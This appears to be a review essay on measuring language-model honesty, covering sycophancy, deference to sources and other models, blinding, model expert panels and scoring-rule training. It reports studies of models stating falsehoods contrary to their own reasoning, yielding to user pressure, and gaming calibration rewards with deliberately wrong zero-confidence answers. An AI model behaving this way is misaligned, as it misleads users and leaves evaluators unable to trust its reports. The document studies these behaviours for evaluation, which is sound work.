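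All of these sources influenced the models' answers. Professors, textbooks and tools had much more influence than the user, who had somewhat more than an acquaintance. The models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher past accuracy (20%, 50% or 90%). For most models, a user who merely reported that a lookup tool had returned C was nearly as persuasive as the tool itself. In another test, the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, and models that changed their answer mostly sided with the more credible source.

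Following a source that turns out to be wrong can still be rational. Suppose a model's credence is 0.80 in the right option, 0.10 in a wrong option, C, and 0.10 in the other eight options combined. A source that is right 90% of the time names C, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. The model's credence in C should then rise to 0.90. If the source is right only 20% of the time, that credence should rise to just 0.20, and the model should keep its answer. Shapira and colleagues recorded which option the four models chose, not their credences, so their results show that the models respond to a source's reliability but not whether they respond by the right amount.

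They then added questions that the models had got wrong, with the user or source suggesting the correct answer, so that half of the suggestions were helpful. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, so its answers depended very little on who made the suggestion. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. A test of sycophancy alone would make Opus 5 look much better than Sonnet 5, but Opus 5 also rejected most suggestions from experts, textbooks and tools, including ones that would have corrected a mistake.

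Telling the models not to defer to the user also made them less receptive to credible sources. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore recommends separately measuring how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user offers no new information and how often it corrects a wrong one when given evidence. Training against sycophancy needs the same check, including training that uses "truth serums", scoring methods that reward honesty when nobody knows the right answer.

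Experiments on smaller models suggest that deference to users is hard to separate from deference to reliable sources because the two depend on some of the same weights. Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported deference to the user in Llama-3.1-8B, and set them to zero. The model yielded to users on 38% of test questions instead of 57%, and its scores on most general tasks barely changed. But it also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. A search for the weights that supported deference to reliable sources found about a third of the same 1,000. Repeating the original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the weights for the two kinds of deference are related but far from identical.

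In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar (2026) stresses the difference between deference to sources and deference to users. A single note from a "verified source" flipped 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. In three families of open models, removing an internal direction associated with sources cut compliance with sources by 65 to 80 percentage points, while removing the direction associated with users reduced it much less. Both results can be true if the two kinds of deference share some internal mechanisms. The safest course for an evaluator is to test both kinds.

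### When the user can't see the answer

If a model agrees with the user only to please them, it should have less reason to agree when the user will never see the answer. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling the model either that the user would see its answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. Both times, they told it that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim moved the answers by about the same amount either way.

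A model that ignored the instructions would produce the same result, so the team ran two checks. They asked the models who would receive the output and what determined the score. They also added a game in which "RELAY" earned points only if the user received the response, while "SAFE" earned a fixed number of points whoever received it. In one version RELAY was worth 0.8 and SAFE 0.4, so the best choice depended on who received it. In another, RELAY was worth 0.3 and SAFE 0.5, so SAFE was always better. The second version could detect a model that chose RELAY whenever the user was the recipient.

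The result is evidence against the idea that models keep a private answer and give a different one to please the user. It fits better with the idea that the claim changed the model's assessment of the question. But it doesn't establish that the model's belief changed. Post-training may have produced a habit of agreeing regardless of who sees the answer. The models may also have understood the instructions without believing them. And both versions promised to reward only correctness, which ordinary conversations don't do. That promise may have removed most of the reason to flatter from both versions, leaving no difference to find.

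A more direct test would follow the user's claim with a task that depends on the fact without mentioning it, such as Slocum and colleagues' smart oven task. If the model agrees that cakes bake at 450°F but then programs the oven for 350°F, its agreement did not reflect what it believed.

### Opinions, doubts and second thoughts

A user can also express doubt without offering another answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) compared the two kinds of pressure in eleven models. It replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection and asked for a second answer both times, because a model may change its answer simply because it is asked again. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer without an objection in up to 26% of cases on long arithmetic problems.

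On 240 moral questions, a fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the replay without an objection. A mild expression of doubt added only 5 points. For Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13 points and the doubt added 22. Across ten of the models, susceptibility to opinions was almost unrelated to susceptibility to doubts.

Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could check whether a changed answer was an improvement. When a user objected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% for most kinds of objection, and most of these replies reached the right answer. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing working, and under an opposing opinion it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. Counting only changed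 answers would not distinguish these two behaviours.

An opposing opinion also has more effect when a model is uncertain. On the moral questions, the effect was about 40 points larger where a model's repeated answers were divided than where they all agreed. Bayes' rule predicts some of this difference. A contrary view from a source that is right 60% of the time should lower a model's confidence in its answer from 0.55 to 0.45, which changes the answer, but should lower a confidence of 0.95 only to 0.93, which doesn't.

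In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this idea to separate two kinds of yielding. They asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times, then had a user suggest an additional wrong option. On economics questions, the models switched 10% of the time when all their earlier answers had agreed and 38% of the time when they hadn't. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 5.5% and 21.9%. Guo and colleagues call switching after unanimous answers "pure sycophancy". That label is too strong, because a model can give the same best guess 100 times and still be quite unsure of it, as the smoking example showed. Also asking the model to state a probability would help identify those cases.

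### Twenty-five turns of disagreement

Models agree more with users who persist. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user who was sure of a false belief and had to argue for it in a new way at every turn. The conversation ended after 25 turns, or earlier if the tested model collapsed, meaning that it stated the falsehood as a general truth in its own voice. This table gives results for 100 questions with a false factual assumption. The last column covers only the collapses for which the team could read the model's reasoning.

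| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns | Correct fact still in the reasoning at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | Reasoning not available |

Between 2% and 8% of the conversations count as collapses only because the model never gave the correct fact. Collapses were less common on questions built around a stereotype, where 20% to 62% of conversations collapsed within 25 turns.

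The last column is the best evidence here that models sometimes say what they don't believe. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically, and kept to this until the twelfth turn, when it agreed with the user. Its reasoning in that turn described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out.

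Some cases are less clear. Another model, Claude Fable 5, judged whether the reasoning contained the correct fact, and a model can mention a fact while persuading itself that the fact is false. Some models may also have decided to humour a user who had been arguing badly for a dozen turns. Even so, the content of the arguments can't explain much of the yielding. The models' positions weakened after 44% of emotional appeals, which offer no evidence about traffic lights, but after only 20% of appeals to (faulty) logic.

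These results are compatible with the audience experiment. Shapira and colleagues gave their models one claim and had them reply with a single letter, whereas Tang and colleagues kept pressing theirs. A single remark may mostly change how a model assesses the question, while repeated pressure may lead it to agree even when its own reasoning contradicts that answer. Models don't always yield more under repeated pressure, though. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle both images and text, and found that the rate of sycophantic reasoning in Grok 4.2 fell from 37% under a single challenge to 11% under repeated ones.

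### Agreement with other models

A model may also defer to other models. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapts a classic psychology experiment in which people hear a group unanimously give an obviously wrong answer. The researchers showed 12 open models seven other participants all giving the same wrong answer, on tasks ranging from comparing the lengths of lines to multi-step logic. The models switched from their own answer to the group's 13.3% of the time, and 6.7% of the time when they reasoned before answering.

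How much weight a unanimous group deserves depends on how independent its members are. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.70, and seven independent sources that are each right 60% of the time all contradict it, the model should drop to about 0.12. If the seven always make the same mistakes, they count as one source and the model should drop only to 0.61. Seven copies of one model are far from independent. Zou and Liu found error correlations above 0.9 even between models from two companies.

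Soffer and colleagues found that models followed a majority from their own family more often than one from a different family, although the own-family majority should count for less, other things being equal. Models adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time when the others belonged to their own family and 6.9% of the time when the others were GPT models. The rise from 13.3% to 16.4% could be due to chance, but the fall to 6.9% was statistically significant.

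Meaningless labels had an even larger effect. The researchers told each model that it belonged to Group Blue, and that the other participants were in either Group Blue or Group Green. The models followed a unanimous Blue majority 16.4% of the time and a Green one 4.2% of the time. The colours are unrelated to who is likely to be right, so rational updating cannot explain this gap.

In the original human experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. An ally from the majority's own group made no difference to the models. When the majority shared the model's group and the ally didn't, conformity rose to 21.4%. So if the members of a model panel see each other's answers, one correct member can't be relied on to stop the others from following a wrong majority.

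### Blinding

SHELF, IDEA and Delphi all limit social influence by controlling what experts see of one another's answers. With a model, the evaluator can go further and remove other people's opinions altogether, which is called blinding.

Asking the model to disregard the opinion is a poor substitute for leaving it out. When Christian and Mazor told models to ignore race and gender, the instructions backfired. They also wrote 60 disputes between two people, such as roommates who disagree about washing up. Each prompt gave both sides in full, and only the labels showed which side was the user's. Changing the labels moved GPT-4.1's preference by an average of 9.3 in log-odds, roughly the distance between 1% and 99%, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's by 16.1.

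Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as if it didn't know, reduced the bias but left much of it. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other person by 5.9. It had apparently learned which direction to correct in, but not by how much. Qwen remained strongly biased under every instruction.

Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q", so a fresh copy of the model had no information about which side to favour. They then showed the copy's verdict to the original model, whose context still identified the user's side. This greatly reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. That is possible, but the "my side" and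 "their side" labels were still in the original model's context and may have influenced its second decision as they had its first. An evaluator can avoid this problem by recording the copy's blinded verdict directly.

A blinded answer also serves as a baseline for measuring how much weight a model gives to opinions. The evaluator asks the question three times in fresh contexts: once with no opinion, once with a third party's and once with the user's. Suppose the answers are 0.70, 0.61 and 0.35. By the earlier calculation, the model's answer moved as if the third party were right 60% of the time and the user 81% of the time. Unless the user has special knowledge, the difference measures sycophancy.

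A question can imply the user's opinion without stating it, so removing the opinion takes some care. "How do the weight sensors at traffic lights work?" implies that the user believes traffic lights use weight sensors. A neutral version is "How do traffic lights detect cars?" Removing the user's opinion also can't undo a general preference for popular answers that the model learned from human raters.

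In an honesty test, a blinded answer shows what the model believed before it saw the opinion. If the model gives a claim a probability of 0.70 when blinded and later tells a user 0.35, it may have lied or changed its mind. To find out which, the evaluator has to measure the belief again with the opinion still in the context, using a task that relies on the claim and gives the model no one to agree with.

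## Does a panel of models work like a panel of experts?

Human protocols use several experts because people with different knowledge make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. A panel of models is much quicker to assemble, and can consist of different models or of copies of one model that each play a different expert. Either kind may produce good forecasts, but an evaluator who wants to know what one model believes also has to ask whose opinion the panel's answer represents.

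### A Delphi study without people

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced everyone in a Delphi study with a language model. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Five copies of a model receive the same question and evidence. Each also receives a persona, a description of an expert to play. The cybersecurity panel has a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
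2. Each copy gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons without seeing the other answers.
3. A model acting as mediator summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to anyone.
4. Each panellist reads the summary and confirms or revises its estimate. A mean or median then combines the final estimates.

Nobody can check most of the numbers such a panel is meant to supply, like the probability that a ransomware attack on a hospital succeeds. Lorenz and Fritz therefore tested the panel on how often AI agents complete the tasks in three cybersecurity benchmarks, which they could check. They hid one agent's success rate, gave the panel the other agents' rates and descriptions, and asked it to estimate the missing rate.

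The panels did well. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and true rates was between 0.91 and 0.98 on all three benchmarks. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. Memory probably explains little of this success, because when the models had to recall the rates on one benchmark without any data, their errors were about three to four times as large.

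When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations fell to −0.22 and −0.40 on two benchmarks. On the third, where the comparison was within each type of task, the correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.30. The negative values arise because removing a strong agent's score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so a panel that guesses near that average will guess lower for strong agents than for weak ones. With the names visible, the panel could use prior information about each agent.

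The panellists' ranges were less useful. They contained the true rate in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The prompts asked for plausible ranges without specifying a probability, so there is no target percentage to compare these figures with, but a user couldn't treat the ranges as 95% intervals.

The benchmark tests also stopped after the first round, so they can't show whether the summary and revision improve the answers. They show that averaging five answers from a capable model works well on this task.

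### Comparison with three human studies

Lorenz and Fritz ran the full two-round procedure on questions from three studies that had asked human experts about malware (Murray et al., 2025), ransomware (Barrett et al., 2025) and melting ice sheets (Bamber et al., 2019).

| Human study | What the experts estimated | How the model panels compared |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | The chance of successfully developing malware with help from AI at five levels of ability | GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5.0 points on average, and Opus 4.1 by 12.8 |
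| Barrett and colleagues | Ten quantities, including the number of attackers | Close on probabilities, but with the most capable AI, the median number of attackers was 27 for GPT-5.1, 175 for Opus 4.1 and 30 for people |
| Bamber and colleagues | Sea-level rise from ice sheets up to the year 2300 | For 2050 with strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 mm, compared with 120 mm for people |

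The malware result is weaker than it sounds because Murray and colleagues had two human panels that differed by 16.6 points on average, so a model close to one had to be far from the other. The models stayed near the human estimates when the question was close to a known starting value, and diverged from them on questions about distant dates and open-ended counts. People also disagree most on those questions, so the comparison can't show which estimates were right.

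### A question with two meanings

One gap between the human and model estimates in the ransomware study came from different readings of a question, not different opinions about risk. In the experts' worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The question was about the average ransom across successful attacks. The human experts took this to mean the average among victims who pay, and started from $550,000. Four of the five panellists in each model panel also counted the victims who pay nothing, and started from 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000.

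Lorenz and Fritz discovered this by reading the models' reasoning, then reworded the question to ask explicitly for the amount paid when a victim pays. Every panellist's first estimate for the least capable AI was then within 6% of $550,000.

The models gave much lower ransom figures than the experts because they had answered a different question, and their reading fitted the wording at least as well. Someone who saw only the original numbers might have concluded that the models believed ransoms were much smaller. In an honesty test, the same difference in interpretation could make a truthful model appear to be lying. Asking for reasons doesn't always reveal the difference. GPT-5.1's written reasons included the multiplication, but Opus 4.1's didn't, and the cause was visible only in the reasoning it produced before answering.

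The second round made the problem worse. One Opus panellist had read the question the way the people did and estimated $575,000. After the mediator reported a panel average of $254,000 and noted that one expert was much higher, the panellist cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier and should moderate. The corresponding GPT-5.1 panellist kept its figure and correctly suggested that the others had included the chance of payment in their estimates. This is a good argument for collecting private estimates with reasons, as Delphi does, and for reading those reasons before asking anyone to revise.

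### What the personas add

Personas are supposed to supply the variety that a human panel gets from its members' different careers. On the ransomware questions, two personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona on the two models differed by 4.8 points. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Each panel contained only one model, so the summary could not directly narrow the gap between models.

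Lorenz and Fritz also replaced the five security experts with five identical "superforecasters" on the malware questions. The panel average moved by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. The detailed biographies therefore mattered less than the choice of model. These results also mean that close agreement at the end of a persona panel is a poor measure of how certain the answer is. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking instead at the spread in the first round and at the disagreement between different models.

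Personas can also reduce accuracy. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that expert personas lowered scores on a broad knowledge test from 71.6% to 68.0%. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details in the description could lower performance by almost 30 points. A persona can thus change how well a model answers without giving it new knowledge.

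### Why the errors have to differ

Suppose that each of N estimates has a typical error of σ, that the errors are zero on average, and that any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is

σ × √((1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N)

If five estimates are each typically wrong by 10 points and their errors are uncorrelated, their average is typically wrong by 10 × √(1/5), or about 4.5 points. If the errors correlate at 0.8, the average is typically wrong by 10 × √(4.2/5), or about 9.2 points. Adding more panellists would barely help, because even an unlimited number would leave an error of about 8.9 points. N estimates whose errors correlate at ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) independent ones, so these five are equivalent to about 1.2.

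Real correlations can be at least this high. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions that require a rough estimate of a quantity. Across questions, the errors in two answers correlated at 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and at 0.59 when they came from different models. Thirty answers from one model were therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers, and averaging them typically reduced the error by 1.7%. The models were small and ran without extended reasoning, so stronger models may behave differently.

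Models from different companies can still make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, so the three forecasts were worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which would make three people worth roughly 1.9 to 2.5. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. These models are old, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so newer models may not be more independent.

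Disagreement determines how much averaging can gain. If p is each forecast, m is their average, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

(m − y)² = average of (p − y)² − average of (p − m)²

The last term measures disagreement. Two forecasts of 60% and 80% for an event that happens have squared errors of 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 10 percentage points from their mean of 70%, so the disagreement term is 0.01, and the squared error of the mean is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. Averaging two personas that are 2.4 points apart would reduce the squared error by only about 0.0001.

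In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) used this result to explain which models make the best forecasting team. They scored all 101 permitted ways of choosing five forecasts from five models on 113 questions about world events. The best team combined two forecasts from a model specially trained for forecasting with one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate on its own, but leaving it out reduced the team's accuracy the most, because its forecasts were less like the others. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost interchangeable. The researchers chose and scored the team on the same questions, so the size of its advantage may differ on new ones.

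Using a variety of models can't make up for weak ones on the panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the mistake often looked like a consensus.

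### What happens when models talk

Discussion can help if the models are different. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a chat room and asked them to agree on an answer. When the models estimated the number of discs in a jar from a photograph, the agreed answer had about 16% less squared error (on a logarithmic scale) than the average of their three private estimates. Discussion did not help groups of three copies of the same model. Mixed groups' agreed answers were also better than the average of their private answers when they judged research papers and forecast the 2026 football World Cup.

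Even so, Google's model alone beat the mixed group on the jars and the football, and Anthropic's alone beat it on the papers. A mixed panel is therefore most useful when nobody knows in advance which model is best. If seed questions, as used in Cooke's classical model, can identify the best one, relying on it alone may work better.

Debate between copies of one model mostly makes their answers more alike. After three rounds of debate in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, the spread of answers within a team had typically fallen by 93%, while the error common to all of a model's answers had hardly changed. Debate improved the answers slightly, but letting each copy revise alone improved them at least as much. An evaluator who saw only the final answers could easily mistake their agreement for a sign that the copies had learned something.

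*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) describes the same danger in groups of models that re-enacted human discussions of a puzzle. The models agreed more than the people had. On an altered version of the puzzle with the same logic, groups that agreed almost completely were mostly wrong.

Confidence is just as unreliable a guide to accuracy after a debate. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), the models' second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for those given with 60% to 70% confidence. In an extreme example from *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of a small model reported an average confidence of 98% on hard arithmetic problems but got only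 14% of them right.

Arguing for a side can push confidence up further. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates between ten models. After each of three speeches, the models privately stated their chance of winning, and the average rose from 72.9% to 83.3%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance, although the two chances should add up to 100%. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance was exactly 50%, the average still rose to 57.1%.

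People start with a similar bias. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. Their own experiment used older models and gave each one a side to defend, so it is better evidence about advocacy than about Delphi, which asks panellists for their best estimate. The result is still a reason to record a model's credence before assigning it a position.

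### Agreement as a test of truth

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement among answers can substitute for checking them. They asked five open models yes-or-no questions about common sense, general facts, expert subjects and future events. Each model answered each question 25 times at each of two temperatures, and the researchers combined the answers by majority vote, by stated confidence and by other rules. No rule consistently beat a single answer, and on future events every rule did about as well as guessing.

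Another experiment tested whether models agree only because they share knowledge. The models were shown strings of random characters and told to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance would predict, scoring as high as 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models can therefore agree because of shared habits as well as shared knowledge.

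The models were also better at predicting what other models would say than at identifying the truth, which is a reason for caution about scoring methods that compare respondents with each other. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using predicted agreement to flag questions that may need outside evidence, such as a search or a human check.

Their question sets were small, with 35 to 100 questions each, and the open models they used answered in one word. The results show that unanimity has no fixed value as evidence. An evaluator can measure how often unanimous answers to seed questions are right in a particular field, but should expect that rate to differ in other fields. The results don't rule out gains from averaging, which Aitchison and colleagues found when they mixed stronger forecasters.

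### Whose belief is the average?

Suppose one model has a credence of 0.90 that a drug is safe and another has a credence of 0.30. Their average is 0.60, which neither model believes. If the first model tells a user 0.60, a test based on the panel average would score the answer as perfectly honest, although the model has understated its own credence by 30 percentage points.

Human panels have the same feature, but it does no harm when the aim is to get a good number for a decision. Panels of models can serve this purpose too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists simulated experts as a possible replacement for, or supplement to, human ones and recommends using them within a structured process such as Delphi. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) proposes a more limited role, in which a model assists a panel of people under an expert facilitator. In either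 arrangement, the people should give their first estimates before they see the model's, or they may anchor on its number.

When one model answers as several personas, it is less clear whose opinion the average represents. A model playing a compliance officer may give its own estimate, or the estimate it expects a compliance officer to give. Lorenz and Fritz's personas gave similar estimates, which suggests that they mostly drew on the same underlying one. But if the model played a cautious expert by giving lower numbers, including that persona would move the average away from the estimate the model gives without a persona.

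The most useful panel for measuring one model's beliefs consists of many copies of that model, with no personas and no contact between them, although this panel does worst at forecasting. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a model's repeated answers to a question vary almost independently around its typical answer. Averaging 30 answers removes most of the random variation but leaves the model's characteristic mistake in place. Evaluators need to keep that mistake, which forecasters would want to remove, because it is part of what the model believes.

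The two purposes therefore call for different designs:

| Choice | To forecast the world | To measure one model |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Accurate models with different errors | Repeated runs of the model under test |
| Personas | Optional, if seed questions show that they help | None for the main estimate |
| Discussion | Worth testing between different models | None before recording the answer |
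| Result | One combined forecast | The model's typical answer and its spread |

Personas are still useful in the second design as a test of stability. If the model's credence in a medical claim changes when it plays a librarian instead of an accountant, the evaluator has less reason to treat that credence as a settled belief. The evaluator can also check whether a question is ambiguous by asking other models how they interpret it. If some interpretations of "average ransom" include victims who pay nothing and others don't, the evaluator should rewrite the question before comparing any model's answer with its answer under pressure.

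## Can scoring rules or truth serums make a model's answers honest?

Rewording a question or clearing the context changes what a respondent sees before answering, but it doesn't give the respondent a reason to report what it believes. Economists and statisticians try to provide one by making honesty the best-paid strategy. If the truth will eventually be known, the payment can depend on how close the answer was to it. Otherwise, the payment has to depend on what other respondents say.

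### Why a squared penalty rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes that it will rain tomorrow with probability p, but is free to report any number r. She pays a penalty of (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it stays dry. Her expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her report affects only the term (r − p)², which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. The expected penalty is therefore lowest when she reports her belief. If she believes 0.70, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she reports 0.70 and 0.25 if she reports 0.90.

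This penalty, the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, which is a reward or penalty that gives the best expected score for reporting one's true probability. Some sensible-looking penalties aren't proper. If the penalty were the distance between the forecaster's report and the outcome, its expected value would be p + (1 − 2p)r. For any p above 0.5 this falls as r rises, so she should report 100% whenever she thinks rain is more likely than not. The logarithmic score, which is ln(r) if it rains and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't, is proper, and its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit.

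The derivation assumes that the forecaster cares only about her average penalty. If she dislikes risk, she may shade her report towards 0.50, where the penalty is 0.25 whatever the weather. If she sells umbrellas, she may accept a small penalty to overstate the chance of rain. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, dealt with risk by offering a fixed prize that the forecaster wins if her error is smaller than a randomly drawn number. Honest reporting then gives her the best chance of winning, whatever her attitude to risk.

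People still misreport under this rule. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the probability that a red urn had been selected over a blue one, then asked them to report that probability for a chance of winning $8. All the students were told that an accurate report would maximize their chance of winning. Those who also saw the exact odds of winning misreported the probability 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who didn't. When students saw the odds, their false reports tended to move towards 50%.

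Many students apparently accepted a slightly lower overall chance of winning in return for better odds if the less likely urn was drawn. A student who knows that the probability of red is 0.80 and reports it has a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 0.70 changes these to 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. A calculator that worked out the overall chance reduced false reports only to 32.5%.

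Both groups faced the same payments, so the experiment is evidence only against explaining the payments in detail, not against paying people. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which proper incentives worked better than unpaid questions. But *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a newer online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which the theoretically better schemes didn't always produce better data than simply asking.

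### Promising a score and training on it

A prompt can tell a model that a squared penalty will apply to its answer, but if the evaluator calculates the score after the conversation and does nothing with it, the score has no effect on the model. Mentioning the penalty may still change the answer, because post-training rewards models for following instructions and doing well at whatever task a prompt describes. In that case the mention works as a request for accuracy, and the proof that honest answers minimize the expected penalty has no bearing on whether the model complies. The next section describes a test that compares a plain prompt with one that names a squared-error score.

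Training is different because the score changes the model, whether or not the model has any desires. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers often use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stated confidence has no effect on this reward, so nothing discourages a model from claiming to be certain, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) expects such training to produce overconfidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a squared penalty. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states, the reward is

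c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p). This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

The 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. One or both paragraphs had been removed from two-thirds of the questions. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. The last column averages the results on six other sets of questions, on subjects such as trivia, mathematics and science.

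| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, then a prompt to analyse uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Reward with the squared penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The prompt to analyse uncertainty helped a little. The squared penalty nearly eliminated the error on the kind of question used in training, but left an average gap of 21 percentage points on other questions.

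### When the penalty rewards wrong answers

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score to train the confidence a model states in an answer it has already given. If training can also change the answer, a model scored only on its confidence can get the best possible score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. In Damani and colleagues' formula, without the reward for being right, the best expected score for an answer with probability p of being correct is −p(1 − p). This is highest, at zero, when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, and a certainly wrong answer is much easier to produce.

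Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. After training on the squared or logarithmic score alone, a small Qwen model got almost no questions right. Adding a reward for correctness had a subtler effect when the penalty was too large. If the squared penalty is doubled, the best expected reward for an honest attempt is p(2p − 1), where p is the probability that the answer is right. This is negative when p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns about zero, so it scores better on any question the model would probably get wrong.

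The results mostly followed the theory. Doubling the penalty cut accuracy on questions with missing paragraphs, from 63% to 53% on easy ones and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed on another. In some cases the model wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated and not a lie, but doesn't show what the model could have worked out.

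### A belief or a new habit?

A forecaster's p is her own degree of belief, whereas in training p is how often the model's answers to similar questions turn out to be right. The two match if the model learns to base its stated probability on its own uncertainty, but it could also learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong and state a suitable probability for each kind.

A comparison by Damani and colleagues suggests that good calibration doesn't require access to a model's beliefs. They trained a second model to read the answers and reasoning of a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward and predict which answers were correct. The second model's calibration error was 0.07 on the training task and 0.24 on other questions, close to the 0.03 and 0.21 of the model that learned to state its own confidence.

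There is also some evidence that the model learned more than a habit. When the trained model assessed the same answer several times, it usually gave similar confidence. On the training task, its confidence in competing answers to a question added up to about 100%, as it should when only one can be right. On unfamiliar questions the total was often higher, so the model still gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

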